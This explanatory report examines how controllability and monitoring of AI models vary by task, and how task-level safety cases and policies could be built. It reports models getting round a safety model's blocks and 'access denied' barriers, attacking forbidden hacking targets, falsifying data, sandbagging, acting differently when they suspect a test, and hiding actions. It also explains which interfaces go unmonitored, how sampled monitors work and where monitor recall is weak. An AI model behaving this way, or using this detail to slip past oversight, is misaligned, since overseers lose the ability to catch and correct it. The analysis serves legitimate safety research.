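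Some of the best evidence comes from tests that OpenAI built after it trained Astra. In one, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another, which used barriers such as "access denied" errors, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also planted tempting but forbidden targets in very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI had not trained Astra on traps of this kind.

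In a test in simulated workplaces, the improvement varied with the type of harm. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, with and without a policy in the prompt that tells the model when to ask for approval.

| Outcome | Sol | Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Leak of data | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
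| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Any of these or other harms | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Astra did better than Sol in every row, so its advantage held across types of harm. The policy's effect was less consistent. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but Sol's data leaks by little more than a third, and it did not reduce Astra's leaks. OpenAI had also trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and follow this policy, so the workplace test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the tests built after training.

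A model's advantage over an older one also isn't enough to set an upper limit on its risk. Astra respected every block from the second model but worked around 19% of the other barriers. It ignored every planted target in OpenAI's hacking test but attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs when the rules didn't mention the internet. Both hacking tests checked whether Astra would stay within bounds when a problem was too hard, so a company that had seen only OpenAI's result might have expected a rate close to zero in AISI's test.

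The two results may partly reflect how Astra interpreted the tests. It often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it may have been bolder because it thought no real system was at risk. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

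If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, good results on many different tests may not carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulations based on real conversations came much closer to real use on this measure, which is a strong reason to prefer them. In the Codex simulation, Astra still voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of runs, but Astra's advantage grew slightly when runs with such suspicions from either model were excluded. Suspicions that a model doesn't write down could still affect the result.

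The 25 experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about whether training models to be easier to oversee will work outside training, because a model might learn to cooperate only when it thinks it is in training.

Evidence that models behave better across tasks also concerns only p in the formula. The monitor's recall seems to carry over less well between tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted targets, a monitor with the full context caught every successful attack. But when OpenAI told Astra or Sol to give deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none. The two monitors were different, but high recall on hacking doesn't guarantee high recall on sandbagging.

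A model can therefore misbehave less often without posing less risk. Suppose Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol on some task, but the monitor catches 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 80% of Astra's. The monitor then misses twice the share of Astra's misbehaviour, so both models have the same rate of undetected cases.

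## Do current safety policies and laws assess models or uses?

Current safety policies and laws assess both models and uses, but unevenly. AI developers rate whole models in a few domains where a failure could be catastrophic, then apply safeguards to particular products, interfaces and customers. The European Union has one set of rules for models and another for uses. These policies and laws rarely require anyone to measure monitorability, calibration or steerability on each task a model performs.

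### OpenAI's ratings by domain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three domains in which a model could cause it. In each domain a model can reach a High or a Critical threshold, which triggers safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), its ratings differ from GPT-6 Astra's in one domain:

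| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | below High | High |

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

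Each rating still combines results from several tasks. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was High in biology and chemistry, and the model passed the indicative threshold on three. It scored 55.8% on virology troubleshooting, above the 31% threshold, but 41.4% on correcting errors in published lab protocols, below the 54% threshold. OpenAI rated the whole domain High as a precaution.

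Judging a model by its strongest task makes sense for a dangerous capability, because someone who wants to do harm can choose the tasks the model is good at. A cautious assessment of controllability would instead use the task on which the model is least controllable.

OpenAI also infers some test results from others. It skipped the tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. This assumes that a model that ranks lower on one set of tasks will also rank lower on another. GPT-6 Sol, the mid-priced model, outscored Astra by tiny margins on two of the four Critical tests despite a lower virology score, but neither model reached a threshold. The inference is probably harmless here, but it would be much riskier for monitorability, where two models in the study by Van Deventer and colleagues swapped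 places by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Monitorability has no rating of its own. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track against thresholds. The Astra system card gives monitorability results by test environment and includes a promise that OpenAI will not accept "further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. In September, OpenAI gave no figure for the limit and did not apply it to each environment separately. A limit on the average could miss a serious decline on one task, just as Ouro-2.6B's average stayed steady despite a 14-point drop in science.

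Most everyday harm also falls outside the three domains. OpenAI publishes health scores for Astra, including 64.7 on a test based on clinicians' conversations, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But no health score triggers a safeguard, because a wrong dose for one employee is not severe harm as the framework defines it.

### Which uses of Astra does OpenAI monitor?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only domain whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. Astra's rating is therefore about hacking, but the resulting monitoring also covers its unrelated tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

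How much monitoring a customer gets depends mainly on the interface. Companies that build their own software on Astra reach it through an application programming interface (API), and OpenAI offers more than one:

| Where the customer uses Astra | Misalignment monitoring | Can the monitor stop the work? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, with tools | yes | yes, and the user can sometimes review and resume it |
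| Responses API, with saved reasoning or a continuous connection | yes | yes, but the user can't resume it |
| Responses API, with neither | yes, one request at a time | no, it can only send alerts |
| Chat Completions API | no | no |

In the third row, the monitor can't connect requests into a complete record of the job. If an agent copies a password in one request and uses it in another, each step may look harmless. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so even where it can stop the work, a harmful action can finish before it intervenes.

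OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. The exclusion makes sense if the main danger is an unauthorised action, but it makes less sense if the answer itself can do harm.

A separate system checks conversations for misuse according to their subject. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a second model examines what the classifier flags and can block the reply. This system is unlikely to make up for the missing misalignment monitoring when Astra gives advice about medicines without using tools, since such questions have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

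Safeguards also depend on the model. OpenAI describes the external misalignment monitoring as a safeguard for Astra-class models. It gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. A company that moves its coding work from Astra to GPT-6 Sol to save money may not have the same monitoring after the switch.

Other decisions depend on the customer. Under its Daybreak Blue programme, OpenAI relaxes Astra's refusals for approved security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI runs a similar programme for vetted biology organisations and makes Astra refuse more often for accounts it considers high-risk.

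OpenAI assessed one product separately. When it launched dots, the always-on agents that run on Astra, it kept the model's domain ratings but repeated many of the alignment and monitoring tests. The share of sabotage that escaped a full-context monitor stayed close to zero. OpenAI also wrote a new test in which a dot worked through a chain of tasks and had to infer what it was allowed to do in each. Reviewers flagged moderate breaches of scope, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of the breaches was severe, but tests of single tasks would have missed this weakness.

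### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also tied a model's safeguards to its abilities in particular domains. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The limits on use targeted those weapons, while the extra security protected the model's weights as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4 came out the same day under a lighter standard. In April 2026 Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, offering it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

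The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for domains such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing it. The company therefore sets capability levels by domain but decides on release for the model as a whole.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares the monitoring results in recent reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind with OpenAI's. Anthropic measures how well monitors do on several adversarial datasets and on two tests of covert sabotage, ShadeArena and LinuxArena. Google DeepMind uses LinuxArena, planted targets, and a version of its own internal codebase. It calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still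 finds the model's chain of thought legible and informative.

These tests focus more on software work, where a grader can check whether the sabotage succeeded, and provide much less evidence about advice. However, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, a category that depends on how much harm a failure could cause. That section comes closer to assessing uses than a rating for cybersecurity or biology does.

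### The two units in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models and high-risk systems separately. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must document it, give other companies the information they need to build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

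Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The provider must evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) objects that such thresholds ignore computation after training. A model might need 10²⁶ training operations to reach some level of ability in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be a factor of ten below the EU threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it. Ignoring computation after training also matters for controllability, because customers choose the reasoning effort, which changes how much a monitor can read.

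A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet the duties on systemic risk. It covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Providers who sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The tests should match how people are expected to use the model, including its tools and surrounding software. The assessment therefore takes some account of use, but only for those large-scale risks, so a provider doesn't have to report, for example, how monitorable the model is on health questions.

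OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three domains OpenAI tracks in the *Preparedness Framework*. Monitorability fits most naturally under loss of control.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are based on a system's intended purpose, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that writes ordinary business software normally isn't, even if both run on the same model. The provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures suited to its purpose, state how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to assessing controllability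 on a task.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these rules would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. The amended dates therefore determine whether a provider already has to comply in December 2026.

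The example company's assistant may not fall under the high-risk rules. Coding isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Health software can count as high-risk if it is a medical device, but a general assistant whose provider doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment may not be one. If the company later used the assistant to screen job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties. It would then be responsible for a system built on a model it did not train and whose full reasoning it may not be able to read.

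Ansari cites Kontosis's related criticism that the Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves largely unresolved who is responsible for harm in deployment. Ansari describes current rules as treating the trained model as the unit of regulation. That description fits the compute thresholds well, but not the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### What medical devices and automated vehicles can teach

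Medical device regulators have long approved products for stated uses. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and specifies the camera. In a study of 900 patients, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90% of those without it. These true positive and true negative rates are for one task, and were measured on the kind of people doctors would use the software to test.

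For automated vehicles, the corresponding idea is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These can include road type, speed, weather and time of day. The first United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, limited such systems to 60 km/h and to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system must ask the driver to take over.

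A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of uses. In Anthropic's figures, the ten most common tasks make up only about a fifth of conversations with Claude. The boundary of the approved use is also harder to detect. A car can measure its speed, but a conversation can drift from explaining a blood test to recommending a dose within a sentence. The company could use a classifier to catch this, but if 200 of 10,000 conversations drifted into dosing and the classifier caught 95% of them, ten people would still get advice outside the approved use.

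Doctors can also use a device outside its approved purpose, but they are trained to judge the risk and are responsible for the decision. An employee who types a question into a chat window may not know that the assistant has an approved purpose. Models also change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by less than 11 weeks, which leaves little time for a study with 900 patients.

These problems are smaller for a product that does one job. If the company built a tool that only converted doses between units, with fixed inputs and no open-ended conversation, it could define and test the tool's use much as a device maker would.

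### Would disclosure reveal differences between tasks?

Developers could help their customers by publishing more about monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended this in its January *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief calls for standard evaluations, with results in model cards "as appropriate", and envisages "a concrete score" for how transparent a model's reasoning is, but it doesn't ask for results by task.

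A single score would help the company make decisions about the model itself, such as whether to give up a small gain in ability to keep the reasoning legible, but the company could not use it to judge whether to trust a monitor on health questions. More detail would be useful because, as the brief explains, monitoring works best against harms that need complex reasoning and misses those that don't.

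Davies and Bearman go further. They argue that monitoring depends on five conditions: the model must need its chain of thought, the text must be readable, it must reflect the real reasoning, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must improve on watching actions alone. For each condition they propose something to disclose:

| Indicator | What developers would disclose | Breakdown |
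|---|---|---|
| Access | raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | none |
| Naturalness | average legibility, on a scale from 0 to 4 | by task type |
| Faithfulness | results of several tests, before and after training | by domain |
| Detection | share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | not required |
| Uplift | how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring | by threat scenario |

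This would reveal some differences between tasks, but no breakdown is required for the row a customer needs most. If 5% of harmful behaviour escaped the monitor in coding and 45% in sandbagging, a developer with equal numbers of cases from each could report only the 25% average.

Uplift alone can't fill the gap, because it doesn't show how often a monitor succeeds. If reading the reasoning raises a monitor's catch rate from 95% to 97% on one task and from 5% to 7% on another, the uplift is two percentage points on both. Developers would also have to publish the catch rates for each scenario. Even then, the scenarios are threats, such as sabotage, so they might not include ordinary work such as advice about medicines.

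Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers can adopt better methods and partly to make the results harder to game. As a result, two developers may report on different tasks. If one reports 90% detection on coding and the other 70% on research, readers can't tell whether the model or the task explains the gap. Davies and Bearman recommend a shared set of threats for detection, which would help make such results comparable.

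They also leave out whether the monitor covers all the relevant traffic. A developer could report excellent detection even if a customer used an interface with no monitor.

Davies and Bearman's audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully disclose uplift but only partly disclose the other four indicators, often covering only one domain or method. They conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their reasoning is persuasive for uplift, but for the other four it shows only that narrower reporting is feasible.

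They also describe a proposal from Greenblatt and colleagues for verified figures on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. These figures would give early warning that a new architecture needs its chain of thought on fewer tasks. But opaque serial depth is a property of the model, so it can't show which tasks have become harder to monitor.

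### The case for each unit

There are strong practical reasons to assess the model. It has one set of weights and one developer, who can read the full chain of thought and change the training. If thousands of customers each ran their own tests, they would repeat much of the same work with less access to the model.

Testing every use would also be expensive. Three models, 20 tasks and four levels of reasoning effort make 240 combinations. A developer who wanted to see 50 cases of misbehaviour in each combination would need 12,000 cases in total. If the models misbehaved in 1% of runs, that would take 1.2 million runs.

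Some properties belong mainly to the model. Dangerous capabilities are one example, and CoT controllability seems to be another. Even if OpenAI restricted its customers to harmless uses, Astra's ability to write exploits would still matter if someone stole the weights, because the restriction would not bind the thief.

The argument for assessing uses is that some results don't transfer well from one task to another. A monitor's catch rate, how often answers given as "90% sure" are correct, and the effect of an instruction can all change with the task, as can the harm from a mistake. Customers can also change the risk after release by giving an agent more permissions or choosing an interface with weaker monitoring, and the developer's assessment can't cover every such choice.

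It therefore makes sense to rate dangerous capabilities once per model and to test controllability on the uses where a failure would do the most harm. Neither the developer nor a company using the model can easily test controllability alone. The company knows what its staff ask and how much harm a wrong answer would do, but the developer has the model's reasoning and the monitor. AISI, a government institute, could not always get summaries of Astra's reasoning through the ordinary user interface, so a customer could hardly test a reasoning monitor without the developer's help.

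## How would a safety case for a single task be written?

A safety case for each task gives the company and the developer a structure for combining what they know.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition that requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a model with no stated use would not meet this definition.

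Suppose the company wants a coding agent to change its software. The top claim might be that the agent will put at most one harmful change a year into the live product. The scope specifies the model version, the reasoning effort, the agent's tools and permissions, and the monitor. Sub-claims support the top claim, for example that the agent rarely attempts a harmful change and that the monitor catches most attempts.

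Each sub-claim needs both evidence and an argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that connects those facts to the claim. If testers plant 36 harmful changes and the monitor catches them all, that result is evidence. It supports a claim about the agent only if the planted changes resemble the ones the agent would make, so the safety case must include an argument that they do. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework on cyberattacks for leaving out this step.

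The case should also state the conditions under which it lapses. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models also covered future models within a stated scope. A company that rents a model needs stricter conditions than a developer does because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the model's owner may update it without the company's agreement.

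Some risk will remain, and someone has to accept it. Safety engineers call this person the risk owner. Under a principle used in British regulation, the owner should reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Feakins and colleagues object that many safety cases for AI start too late. Developers test a finished model, find no problem and argue that it is safe, whereas engineers make an aircraft engine safe through their choices throughout its design. For the company, this means deciding early what the coding agent will be able to change, instead of giving it full access and then testing what it does.

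### When a case can rely on the chain of thought

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for using CoT monitoring in a safety case. Schulz starts from four kinds of argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to cause one (inability), safeguards may stop it (control), there may be evidence that it wouldn't choose to (trustworthiness), or another, trusted AI system may judge it safe (deference). Developers have relied mostly on inability, which becomes harder to argue as models improve.

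Schulz's proposal combines inability with monitoring:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out the dangerous action.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to carry out the action, the monitor will notice.

If both claims are true, the model can't succeed without leaving evidence that the monitor will catch.

To test the first claim, developers run their usual tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in text. They must also stop it from working through the problem in its answer, or they will overestimate what it can do silently. Underestimating is more dangerous, and it may happen because the model underperforms on purpose or because it would do better if it could write filler text, since even meaningless tokens let it do more computation.

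For the second claim, developers try to help the model evade the monitor. They explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide reasoning, give the model private space to plan, and search automatically for better prompts. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, models evaded the monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. Schulz argues that a control case needs a monitor that withstands every kind of help a prompt can give, since a widely used model may well come across descriptions of these methods.

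The proposal accepts hidden reasoning on harmless tasks, so it already depends on the task. A model may format a spreadsheet without writing down any reasoning, provided it can't do anything dangerous without writing down reasoning. But whether a task is harmless depends on what the model could do with its tools, as well as on the user's request. An agent that formats spreadsheets and can also send email needs a test of what it could send without visible reasoning.

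Schulz also considers models that no longer reason in readable text. A separate model might translate their reasoning, and developers could limit the expense by using it only where the risk is high.

This argument suits catastrophes that take many steps, but the company's hazards, such as a rewritten test or a dangerous dose, are often much simpler. The first claim fails for both of these examples, and Schulz says that such routes to harm need a separate case that doesn't rely on CoT monitoring.

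The first claim also becomes harder to defend as models become able to do more without written reasoning. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a much longer no-CoT time horizon than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer could not simply reuse Sol's safety case for Astra.

### One model, two safety cases

The company can now write a case for each of its two uses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

It first needs to know how good each monitor must be. If N is the number of uses a year, p is the rate of harmful cases, s is the share of these that other safeguards stop, and T is the number of undetected cases the company will tolerate in a year, then

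required recall = 1 − T / (N × p × (1 − s))

The coding agent makes 20,000 changes a year. After 3,000 test runs with no harmful change, the company takes 0.1% as the upper limit on the rate of harmful changes, which is 20 a year. The company will tolerate one a year, so with no other safeguard, the monitor would need to catch 95% of harmful changes.

A programmer also gives every change a quick review. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful changes that the monitor misses, a recall of 75% is enough. But a subtle change may fool both the monitor and the reviewer. If reviewers catch only 40% of what the monitor misses, the required recall is about 92%. The company uses this more cautious figure.

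The health assistant answers 10,000 questions about medicines a year, and 0.5% of its answers, or 50, would be dangerously wrong. The company will tolerate one such answer every two years, so T is 0.5 and the monitor would need a recall of 99%. A recall that high is difficult to prove because it takes so many planted cases. By the same calculation as for a clean test record, showing with 95% confidence that recall is at least 92% takes 36 planted cases without a miss. At the same confidence, a recall of 95% takes 59 cases and a recall of 99% takes 299. If the monitor misses one case, proving a recall of 95% takes 93 cases instead of 59.

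The company can make the health monitor's job easier by sending uncertain questions to a pharmacist. Relying on the model is cheaper on average when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an error, is less than the cost of asking a person. The confidence below which a person should decide is therefore

threshold = 1 − cost of asking a person / cost of an error

If a pharmacist's answer costs $20 and a wrong answer does $1,000 of harm on average, the threshold is 98%. For code, a full check costs $40 and a failed change costs $200, so the threshold is 80%. The formula assumes that the person is always right and that the model is well calibrated on the task. If a pharmacist marked 149 answers above the threshold and found no errors, the company could use that result to support the 98% figure.

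Suppose 40 of the 50 dangerous answers fall below the threshold and go to the pharmacist. Only ten are left for the monitor, so its required recall falls from 99% to 95%. The coding agent's threshold doesn't lower the required recall in the same way, because the hazard includes deliberate misbehaviour, and a model that hides a harmful change can also report high confidence in it.

| | Coding agent | Health assistant |
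|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a harmful or unauthorised change reaches the live product | someone acts on dangerously wrong advice about a medicine |
| What the monitor reads | reasoning, actions and changed files | question, reasoning and answer |
| Required recall | 92% | 95% |
| A person decides below | 80% confidence | 98% confidence |
| Instruction test | no forbidden edits in 300 jobs where editing a test is the easiest way to finish | emergency advice comes first in reply to all of 600 messages about chest pain |
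| Fallback | the agent loses write access and a programmer restores the last good version | the assistant withholds its answer and refers the person to a pharmacist |
| Retest after | a new model, monitor, effort setting, tool or permission, or one missed harmful change | a new model, monitor or effort setting, new guidance on medicines, or one missed dangerous answer |

The coding monitor has to check the agent's actions because the agent may make a forbidden edit without reasoning about it. The health monitor compares each answer with a database of medicines, since reasoning that sounds sensible can still lead to the wrong dose. Neither check would reveal that a patient's sex had influenced the advice, so each month the company also sends the assistant questions that differ only in the patient's sex.

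Both monitors must finish before the output takes effect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for irreversible actions. A programmer can usually reverse a code change, but the company can't undo a password leak or take back advice that someone has already followed.

The instruction tests would put the failure rate at no more than about 1% for forbidden edits and 0.5% for chest pain, provided that the 600 messages vary as much as real ones do. The chest pain rule is also partly a format rule, because the emergency advice has to come first, and models follow format rules less reliably than rules about meaning. It would be safer to have an ordinary program display the emergency number whenever a message mentions chest pain, with the instruction as a backup.

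Higher recall also brings more false alarms. If the coding monitor flags 5% of harmless changes, programmers will have to examine about 1,000 false alarms a year, or four each working day, to find at most 20 harmful changes. The company could handle that workload, but it might not be able to if the rate were 30%.

### Turning the cases into a deployment policy

A deployment policy tells staff and software which rules apply to which work. This one is also invented:

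| Task | Model | Minimum reasoning effort | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting code | small | low | quick review |
| Ordinary code changes | large | medium | quick review, or a full check below 80% confidence |
| Changes to tests, logins or payments | small | high | a programmer approves each one |
| Explaining a blood-test result | large | medium | a nurse answers below 95% confidence |
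| Questions about medicines | large | high | a pharmacist answers below 98% confidence |
| Recommending a dose | none | none | a pharmacist answers |
| Anything else | large | high | no tools, and a person checks the output before anyone acts on it |

For each task, the company rules out every model that fails the safety case, however good its average score, and then picks the cheapest of the rest. In the invented comparison at the start of the report, a minimum score of 0.6 on each task would leave both models available for coding but only model B for health.

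The small model handles the most sensitive code if it can do the job, because it can be easier to monitor at high effort. The company's software should set the minimum effort, since a user in a hurry might choose a faster setting.

Tests on listed tasks put almost no limit on the failure rate on unlisted tasks, so the default for unlisted tasks has to limit the harm that a failure could do. Refusing all unlisted work would prevent the most harm from the company's own model, but employees might then take their questions to a personal chatbot that the company can't monitor. A restricted default gives them some help and records their requests. If the same kind of request appears 50 times in a month, the company writes a safety case for it or prohibits it.

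### Objections to task-level cases

Judging by Anthropic's usage figures, people use a general-purpose model for too many tasks to list. The company has an easier problem than Anthropic because it controls which tools and data its assistant can reach, and most of the potential harm comes from a few kinds of work. It can write full safety cases for those and apply the default to the rest. A public chatbot would handle most conversations under the default, and people could not check each one. The objection largely holds for such a product, although the developer could still write cases for a few high-harm areas.

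Agents may also move between tasks within a session, for example from fixing a page layout to editing the login code. The company can attach its rules to actions, so that any edit to a login file needs a programmer's approval, whatever the original request was. Information from earlier tasks also stays in the agent's context, so the strictest rule that has applied so far should stay in force until someone starts a new session with an empty context. The company should also test sequences of tasks, since OpenAI's dots agents went outside their scope more often in longer sequences.

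Advice is harder to sort because it has no file name to trigger a rule. The company needs a classifier to recognise questions about medicines, and the classifier will miss some. If it recognises 95% of them and the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous answers that follow, the two together catch only about 90%. To reach 95% overall, each would need a success rate of about 97.5%. The safety case should therefore count the classifier's misses, and the company should apply the stricter rule whenever the classifier's result is uncertain.

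A safeguard may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example. In another, recounted by Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Measuring recall would not reveal such a gap. The case therefore needs a separate sub-claim that the monitor checks every request, which the company could support by comparing the number of requests served each day with the number checked.

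Some developers deliberately check only a sample. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, one of Anthropic's internal monitors reads all extended reasoning from common agent software but only 5% of another category of reasoning that involves tools. A monitor that reads 5% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads has a 4.5% chance of catching a single incident. If the model misbehaves 50 times, the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it at least once.

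*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another commentary on the August report, explains that Anthropic relies on repetition in this way for harm that it can reverse. The argument is that a model would have to try many times, some attempts would happen where a monitor is reading, and Anthropic would then find and fix the problem. This wouldn't work for advice about medicines, where a single answer can injure someone, so the health monitor has to read everything.

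Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. An agent might add detailed logging in one job and make the log files public in another, exposing customers' passwords. A monitor that reads each job separately could approve both. The company can reduce this risk by having a second monitor review all the week's changes together, and by testing that monitor with planted changes that are harmful only in combination.

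Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* adds that a complex plan shared by many copies of a model would have to pass through text that monitors or employees might read. Anthropic thinks someone would probably notice if such a plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days. That argument is weaker for the two logging changes, because they don't require communication between copies.

Finally, the amount of testing grows with the number of tasks. The two cases above need 1,144 test items: 95 planted failures, 149 marked answers and 900 instruction tests. If a new model arrives every 11 weeks, the company has to repeat them almost five times a year. It can save some work by repeating only the tests that a change affects. For example, if it replaces the monitors but keeps the model, it needs to rerun only the 95 planted failures.

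Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, illustrated with a government system for evaluating tenders. With these, the company would not have to design each case from scratch, but it would still need separate test results for every task. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into rigid standards, and against "paper safety", in which people fill in documents to confirm a decision they have already made. Templates make paper safety easier, but the company could guard against it by having someone other than the author look for reasons why each case might be wrong.

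### A model-level case underneath

Task-level safety cases can't adequately address the risk of a model inclined to deceive people or undermine their control on their own, because it may do so in any task, including one that the company considers harmless. Task-level rules also can't protect against theft of the model's weights. In a layered approach, the developer addresses both risks in a single safety case for the model, and the task-level cases cover monitoring, confidence and steering.

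The evidence for the model-level case, some of which already exists, would include alignment tests, checks for signs of misbehaviour during training, and security measures such as the stricter isolation and encryption of saved models that OpenAI introduced for Astra.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April, comes closest to the layered approach. It separately assesses whether Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security, then applies both assessments to six pathways to harm inside Anthropic. On most pathways, it counts the fact that the model probably has no inclination to do harm as a moderate safeguard. It rates monitoring separately for different kinds of harm, as moderate against targeted sabotage of safety research and hidden weaknesses in code, but weak against frequent, deliberate underperformance.

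The report also shows why a model-level case can't replace tests on tasks. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get round a technical obstacle, and that in fewer than two in a million completions it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic acknowledges that no assessment can cover every situation in which people might use the model. It says some of the remaining risk comes from changes in how its staff use the model, such as new software around the model that brings out previously unseen behaviour.

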